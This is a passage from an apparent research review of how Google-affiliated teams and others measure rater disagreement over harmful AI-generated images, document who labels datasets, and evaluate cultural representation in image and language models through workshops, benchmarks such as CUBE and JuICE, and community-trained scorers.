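Google DeepMind researchers led *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025), with Ding Wang, Mark Díaz, Davani and Prabhakaran among the co-authors from Google Research. The researchers asked people to judge 1,000 pairs, each consisting of a prompt and the image a model had made from it. They divided raters by two genders, three age groups and five ethnicities, which gave 30 groups of roughly equal size. After quality checks, 637 raters remained, and each pair had 20 to 30 ratings. Raters scored how harmful they found a pair and how harmful they thought others would find it.

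The average differences were small. A randomly chosen Black rater has a 57% chance of finding a pair more harmful than a randomly chosen White rater does, where 50% would mean no difference. The figure is 55% for women and men, and 50.3% for the youngest and oldest age groups. Groups that combined traits were more distinctive. Young Black raters, for example, had a GAI of 1.39.

Small average differences can still change the verdict on particular images. In simulations with five raters at a time, the Black, Latino and South Asian groups each flagged 24 to 28 pairs, out of 450 about bias, that everyone else was likely to pass. Google's trained policy raters and two automatic safety filters, LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma, also missed many biased images that the diverse raters found harmful. But the researchers had favored images that divided the policy raters, so the filters would probably do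 better on ordinary ones. The researchers had no demographic data on the policy raters, so they could not tell whether training or background explained the gap between the policy raters and the diverse raters.

This method costs more than asking five people. The researchers recruited 23 to 25 people for each of the 30 groups and paid each person $22.50 for about 37 minutes' work. That comes to roughly $16,000 before platform fees, or $16 per image, which is affordable for a test set but not for every image a company wants to label. Prabhakaran and colleagues suggest starting with a broad pool, finding out which differences among raters matter for the task, and then recruiting a smaller pool that covers those differences.

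Having a language model imitate the raters would be cheaper. Rastogi and colleagues tried this with a small version of Gemma, Google's open model. Its scores had a correlation of only 0.02 with people's, or 0.23 when the prompt described the rater's age, gender and ethnicity. Both correlations are too low for the model to replace human raters, though larger models might do better.

### What the image raters wrote

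Scores alone don't explain why people disagree. *Just a strange pic* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2025) analyzes 5,372 comments that the DIVE raters wrote beside their scores. The researchers did not interview the raters, so they could not ask follow-up questions, and a third of the raters left no comments.

Some raters answered a different question from the one the researchers had asked. They were supposed to focus on the image, but one wrote, "The image isn't harmful but the prompt definitely is." Others treated technical faults as harm, and took a distorted face as a sign of pain. A picture of a man covered in red paint frightened people who mistook the paint for blood. This kind of disagreement comes partly from the task's design, and recruiting a more diverse pool of raters would not remove it.

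The study also suggests that people aren't simply more sensitive to harm against their own group. Women gave higher harm scores than men, and the gap hardly changed when Wang and colleagues removed 350 sexual or gender-related images. For one pair involving the n-word, every non-Black rater called the image unsafe and every Black rater called it safe. This case resembles the slang in the invented example, and a majority vote would have overruled the Black raters, whom the word targets.

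### Recording who labeled the data

Developers who use a dataset can correct for a narrow pool of raters only if they know who the raters were. In *Data Cards*, Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson (2022) designed a structured summary of a dataset's origins, intended uses and limits. Zaldivar was on TASC's 2023 staff list. The three developed the summary while making 22 cards with 12 Google teams, and the standard template covers 31 topics. Thirty experts in a company study could not name an example of excellent documentation but quickly thought of bad ones.

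A data card covers the whole dataset, while *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022), by Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, concentrates on the people who label it. Two of its authors worked at Jigsaw, another Google unit. The paper lists questions for five stages: writing the task, choosing raters, choosing a platform, analyzing the labels and releasing the data. For example, developers record what they paid and how individual answers became final labels. The paper asks about pay because, according to research it cites, the median wage on crowdwork platforms was about $2 an hour.

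*A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024) puts such records into a form that software can read, and uses DICES as an example. However, detailed records could reveal a rater's identity through the combination of age, ethnicity and individual answers, especially in a small pool.

### Whose judgment a model should follow

A company that has measured this disagreement still has to decide what its model does. Davani and colleagues decline to call any culture's labels more correct, and add that a group's different judgments do not necessarily justify a different moderation policy for that group. In 2021, Davani and colleagues had suggested that an international platform could use one model and adjust its predictions to local values. But that would repeat the original problem within each country by giving the majority power over minorities.

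Díaz and colleagues ask developers to state which perspectives they privilege and which they exclude. In their hypothetical case study, a team building a dataset of toxic tweets recruits people who have experienced online harassment. It then rejects anyone who does not label as toxic several tweets that the team considers unambiguously toxic. The developers therefore use their own judgment to decide whose ratings to include, but anyone who reads the documentation can see that they did.

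Simple rules for protecting minorities have problems too. In the invented example, a platform could remove any comment that most of either group finds offensive. This would remove the joke and the insult, as group B wants, but also group B's own slang. If the platform instead followed the group that a comment is about, it would reach group B's answer every time. It would still have to decide which group that is, and what to do when a comment is about two groups that disagree.

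## How the team tests what models know and show of a culture

An AI-generated image can be harmless and still get a culture wrong, for example by showing the wrong temple or putting an Indian soldier in a scene from Bangladesh's war of independence. Members of the team have studied such mistakes with small groups of people from those cultures and with benchmarks that score many outputs. They don't entirely agree about what those scores can measure.

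### Focus groups in South Asia

For *AI's Regimes of Representation* (2023), Qadri, Shelby and colleagues recruited 36 people who knew a South Asian country well: 15 for Pakistan, 13 for India and eight for Bangladesh. Seventeen were academics, and nine worked in museums, the arts or similar fields. Each person attended two 90-minute focus groups. In the first, they discussed good and bad portrayals of their culture, and afterwards they suggested prompts. The researchers turned the suggestions into 120 prompts and ran each one on two of four text-to-image models (DALL-E, Imagen, Parti and Stable Diffusion). In the second focus group, each participant commented on the images from four or five prompts.

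Some images failed to show the subject. The models imitated Monet and Picasso well, but not the Pakistani painter Sadequain. They drew "Heer Ranjha", a Punjabi story about two lovers, as a man alone, dressed like a king.

In other images, the models defaulted to a dominant culture. A request for "a photo of a house of worship" produced Western-looking churches. The models also defaulted to India, putting Hindi text in images for Bangladeshi Language Day. Within India, they favored the north and the upper castes.

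The participants also recognized familiar tropes. One participant from Pakistan would have liked to see Peshawar's markets, frescoes and old woodwork, but got a picture of "a dusty street with a few rickshaws." Peshawar surely has such streets, so the picture would probably have passed an accuracy check.

Four images per prompt are too few to show how often a model fails, and Qadri and colleagues did not try to estimate this. They acknowledge that their English-speaking participants may have been mostly urban and upper-class. The models they tested are now several generations old.

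### A benchmark of dishes, landmarks and art

In *Beyond Aesthetics* (2024), Kannen, Ahmad and colleagues, including Prabhakaran, set out to measure such failures on a large scale. Their benchmark, CUBE, covers food, landmarks and art (including clothing) from Brazil, France, India, Italy, Japan, Nigeria, Turkey and the United States.

The researchers took most of the items from Wikidata, a public database of linked entries. Their software started at a broad entry such as "dish", followed links to more specific entries for up to four steps, and kept those with a country attached. "Bread" has no country, so the software moved on to types of bread and kept filone, which Wikidata lists as Italian. This produced about 500,000 entries. After GPT-4 Turbo removed unsuitable entries and added missing popular items, there were about 300,000. The researchers then used local Google search results to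 find well-known items, checked them by hand and made 1,000 test prompts.

Raters in each country scored images from Imagen 2 and Stable Diffusion XL from 1 to 5 for faithfulness to the prompt and for realism. On faithfulness, Imagen 2 averaged 4.0 for French landmarks but 1.9 for Brazilian food. Kannen and colleagues conclude that both models did worse on countries in the global south, such as Brazil, Turkey and Nigeria, though Imagen 2 scored lower on Japanese landmarks (2.2) than on Nigerian (2.4) or Turkish ones (3.6).

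Imagen 2 scored 4.4 for realism on Brazilian food and 1.3 on American art. Kannen and colleagues warn that raters in different countries may have different standards for realism, which makes comparisons between countries unreliable.

They also measured the variety of images that a model produces for a vague prompt, such as a request for tourist landmarks. Software matched each of eight images to the most similar item in the collection, and the researchers calculated:

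diversity = average quality × (effective number of different items ÷ number of images)

The effective number is a Vendi score, which rises with the number of different items and how evenly the images are spread among them. If eight images show four countries twice each, the effective number of countries is 4 and the second factor is 0.5. The quality figure, between 0 and 1, comes from a program trained on people's preferences among images.

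For food, Imagen 2's second factor was 0.59, equivalent to almost five countries in eight images. Its average quality was 0.27, and its final score was 0.15. At that level of quality, eight dishes from eight different countries would have scored 0.27. Low totals like these therefore reflect the quality program's ratings at least as much as any lack of variety, though Kannen and colleagues treat them as evidence of poor diversity because the maximum is 1.

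CUBE excludes, by design, complex scenes and anything without a clear visual form. It can test whether a model draws a particular mosque correctly, but it cannot detect the dusty street in Peshawar.

### The case for thick evaluation

In *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI* (2025), Qadri, Díaz and colleagues name CUBE as an example of research that assumes a portrayal has one right answer. They also include ViSAGe, which Qadri co-wrote, among studies that tend to leave "representation" poorly defined.

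The word "thick" comes from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. A thin description of a wink would be that someone closed one eye, while a thick one explains what the wink meant. Similarly, a thin evaluation checks the visible contents of an image, and a thick one examines what the image means to people from the culture it shows.

The researchers worked with 37 people in Sri Lanka, Pakistan and India. Participants wrote prompts, reviewed the resulting images alone and then discussed them in four-hour workshops. Their comments covered five kinds of problem:

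- Incorrectness: an object has the wrong form. Sri Lankan participants could not get a correct image of the Lotus Tower, the country's tallest structure.
- Missingness: something expected is absent. One participant saw no beaches in any image of Sri Lanka, though "we are an island."
- Lack of specificity: the details fit another group better, as when the long dresses and hijabs in a picture of Pakistan looked Arab.
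- Incoherence: the parts do not belong together, as when people went boating at a gurdwara, a Sikh place of worship.
- Connotation: the image suggests something unwelcome. Every man in one set of Pakistani images had a beard, which participants associated with Western stereotypes.

Checking a reference photograph could settle the question of the Lotus Tower. Recognizing the other problems requires someone who knows the place, and even then participants sometimes struggled to say what was wrong beyond "there's a vibe".

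Participants also disagreed about what they wanted. Some in Pakistan worried that traditional clothes made the country look backward, while others thought the clothes represented most women accurately. A Kashmiri participant pointed out that including Muslims might count as diversity in the West, but Muslims are the majority where she lives. She also wanted to see Muslim women without hijabs and women who are not Muslim. Qadri and colleagues conclude that communities should help choose the categories for an evaluation, and that evaluators should discuss images with each other as well as score them.

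One objection to workshops is that a developer can't hold one for every new version of a model. Their results also depend on who attends. One participant said that ambassadors would want a cleaned-up Pakistan, whereas "we want to have stray cats". Qadri and colleagues accept that their method is hard to scale and recommend using it alongside thin tests. Kannen and colleagues had already said that CUBE needed community-based work to complement it. The remaining dispute is whether a score for recognizable objects should be called "cultural competence".

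### Supplying outside information

If a language model lacks facts about a culture, a developer can look them up and add them to the prompt. *Towards Geo-Culturally Grounded LLM Generations* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Kinney and colleagues, including Dev and Prabhakaran, 2025) tested two ways of doing this. One drew on a database built from four collections, including CUBE and SeeGULL, and the other used Google Search. The researchers tried the database with Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and OLMo 2 7B, but could use search only with Gemini.

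Gemini did best with search on two multiple-choice tests, one on everyday knowledge and one on social norms. On questions about Ethiopia, search raised its accuracy from 60.3% to 74.2%. When asked to pick Ethiopia's most popular sports team, Gemini chose Real Madrid without search but correctly chose "coffee" (the Ethiopian Coffee Sport Club) with it. The database gave less consistent results. It lacked many facts, and the software often retrieved text about the right country but the wrong situation.

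But search made stereotyping worse. In a test based on SeeGULL, the model had to guess the nationality of, for instance, "a fighter", and the only correct answer was that it was unsure. With search, Gemini chose the stereotyped nationality considerably more often. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues suggest that text from the web can make stereotypes look like facts.

Neither method significantly improved people's ratings of the writing. Gemini wrote stories set in ten countries, and nine raters from each country scored how culturally informed the stories were. The researchers concluded that knowing facts about a culture is different from writing like someone who has lived in it. That seems right, but the experiment doesn't isolate this difference, because with search, Gemini sometimes summarized the topic instead of telling a story, and raters marked it down. The study also used small models,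 and only in English.

### The cultural intelligence framework

*A Unified Framework to Quantify Cultural Intelligence of AI* (2026) also distinguishes knowledge from fluency, though in a different form. It is by Dev, Prabhakaran and 17 colleagues, including Davani, Denton, Shelby, Zaldivar and Qadri. In their view, existing benchmarks each cover only one aspect of culture or one kind of task, and they want a framework that combines them.

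They first divide culture into what people produce, how they behave, and what they know and value. Each of these domains contains narrower topics, such as cuisine, festivals and moral values. They then define cultural intelligence as a set of capabilities:

| Capability | What the model must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cultural sensing | Detect whether a good answer depends on culture | The chemical symbol for gold does not, but advice on tipping does |
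| Cultural scoping | Work out which culture is relevant, or that this is unclear | The dish name "poriyal" suggests a Tamil context |
| Fluency: epistemic fidelity | Retrieve accurate and sufficiently broad knowledge | Rituals at a Christian wedding in Kerala |
| Fluency: representational richness | Show variety and avoid reducing a culture to one image | The most popular musicians of all time |
| Fluency: pragmatic proficiency | Suit the content and tone to local norms | "No worries" in a formal Japanese business email |

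"Fluency" here includes factual knowledge, which Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues had contrasted with it.

One of the framework's examples is the request "Describe a typical breakfast in India." At the sensing stage, the model should detect that the answer depends on culture. At the scoping stage, the word "India" identifies the country, and nothing narrows the request to a region or religion. A fluent answer then contrasts parathas (flatbreads) in the north with idli and dosa (made from a rice and lentil batter) in the south.

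To score the answer, a tester needs an indicator, which is an observable sign of the capability. For this request, Dev and colleagues use "intra-cultural variance", or whether the answer shows the differences within India. This indicator belongs to representational richness. The answer would also have to describe the dishes accurately and suit the person asking, but they highlight one capability per example for simplicity.

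Some indicators are knowledge-based, so testers compare the answer with an outside record, such as a list of a dosa's ingredients. Others are perception-based and depend on people's judgment, such as whether someone from Chennai would find the description natural. Dev and colleagues stress that perception-based indicators need diverse raters, because otherwise a model could score highly by matching the expectations of a dominant culture.

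In the breakfast example, an answer with one northern and two southern dishes still omits the east, the west and the northeast, and a model could learn it as a formula. Another example, about disagreeing with a boss, calls for directness if the user is Dutch and indirectness if the user is Japanese. That comes close to the kind of national generalization the framework's stereotype indicator is supposed to catch.

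Measurement requires a store of cultural knowledge, a varied set of prompts and a scoring rule. Dev and colleagues propose starting the store with sources like Wikidata, filling gaps by questioning language models, and asking communities for knowledge that isn't online. They would keep the store separate from the tests so that researchers could add a new country or update a norm without rebuilding everything.

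They oppose reducing the results to a single number and recommend combining scores according to the purpose. A company launching a product in one country, for instance, could give less weight to global diversity. Where tests use different units, they suggest converting the results into the expected number of errors in a fixed number of queries, or into the number of queries before the first error. To compare two models, testers could count how often each gave the better answer to the same query.

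These methods make different tests comparable, but they don't show how much each error matters. An insulting form of address and a misplaced breakfast dish would each count as one error unless someone weighted them differently. Dev and colleagues offer no rule for setting the weights, and a company could choose ones that favored its own model.

The main text contains no scores for any model. Despite the word "quantify" in the title, the framework is a plan for measurement and does not yet show which models are culturally intelligent or whether the indicators work.

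### Thick evaluation inside the framework

Dev and colleagues call the combination of knowledge-based and perception-based indicators a "thick evaluation". The framework partly answers the earlier critique by covering tone, manners and local resonance, which CUBE left out, and by calling for ethical partnerships with communities. The authors also warn that testing for adherence to dominant norms could reinforce an oppressive status quo.

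But Qadri and colleagues had also objected to researchers choosing the categories. Dev and colleagues took theirs from existing benchmarks and academic literature, expanded the list with a language model's help, and refined it with feedback from some of the authors. Communities would supply knowledge and ratings within these categories. The framework has no step in which raters argue about an answer and perhaps change their minds, as workshop participants did. When norms are harmful, it would let "model builders" override them, which leaves the decision with companies.

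The framework adopts the vocabulary of thick evaluation more than it addresses the critique about who decides. Qadri co-wrote both papers, which suggests that she sees them as compatible. Testers could hold workshops first and derive indicators from them, but Dev and colleagues do not describe such a procedure.

### Whether AI judges notice cultural errors

Human raters are expensive, so Dev and colleagues also consider using language models as judges. They describe these models as increasingly close approximations of human judgment, but warn about the circularity of using AI to grade AI. Two months later, Dev and Prabhakaran published *JuICE* (2026), a benchmark that tests such judges, with co-authors at KAIST in South Korea and Universitas Gadjah Mada in Indonesia.

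The researchers collected 1,050 stories, ideas and pieces of advice that language models had written for users in the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh. Two native speakers and two AI models marked the errors in each response, and the researchers kept an error only if every human who checked it agreed. This left 7,470 marked passages. In one of the errors, a character in a story set in Bangladesh goes to a coffee shop, but local readers would expect a roadside tea stall.

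Other models then acted as judges and tried to find the errors. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had an F1 score of 0.51, where 1 is perfect, and GPT-5.5 scored 0.50. No judge caught more than 48% of the errors that the human annotators had found. The six best judges found 38% to 69% of factual errors about culture, but only 19% to 31% of cases where essential cultural context was missing.

Adding definitions and examples of thick errors to the prompt helped a little. Gemma 4 31B found 38.5% of all errors, up from 34.0%, but it also raised more false alarms, so its F1 rose only from 0.43 to 0.44. A company that relied on such a judge today would miss many of the failures that thick evaluation is meant to reveal.

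*JuICE* required unanimity, so it excluded the kind of contested judgments that had made the South Asian workshops informative. Most of the annotators also came from university communities, so the benchmark may overrepresent what younger, educated people notice.

### Scores built from community judgments

Two outside studies, both involving Microsoft Research, gave communities more control over the standard for judging models. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) held workshops with blind and low-vision people in the United Kingdom and with residents of the Indian states of Kerala and Tamil Nadu. Each group considered two objects, such as a guide cane or the Kasavu saree, a white and gold garment from Kerala. Participants explained how images should and should not show each object. The researchers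 turned these explanations into a scoring guide and explored whether an AI judge could apply it to new images. They report several limitations of such judges.

*Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) uses ratings from community leaders instead of a written guide. The researchers worked with organizations for blind people in Kenya, people of short stature in Kenya and little people in the United States. Each community had already assembled 400 photographs showing how it wanted to appear. The researchers generated new images from descriptions of these photographs, and a designated leader from each community rated them from 1 to 5, aiming for about 300 ratings per community. They then trained a separate copy of Phi-4-Multimodal, a small Microsoft model, to predict each leader's ratings.

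The researchers compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings match and about 0 when they are unrelated. On new images, the three trained scorers reached 0.22, 0.35 and 0.50, while the untrained model was at or below zero. The trained scorers also did better than LLaVAScore, the strongest existing measure, in all three communities, but those differences could be due to chance. When used as filters, the trained scorers let through 20% to 50% of the images that leaders had rated poorly, compared with 95% to 100% for the untrained model. The trained scorers also rejected 10% to 31% of the good images.

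This approach preserves differences between communities better than a single global score would, but it loses differences within a community. Each scorer learned from one leader, chosen because they had first worked with other members to build a consensus. One person's standard can also vary. When the leader for blind Kenyans repeated some ratings, the two sets had an agreement of only 0.54, where 1 is perfect.
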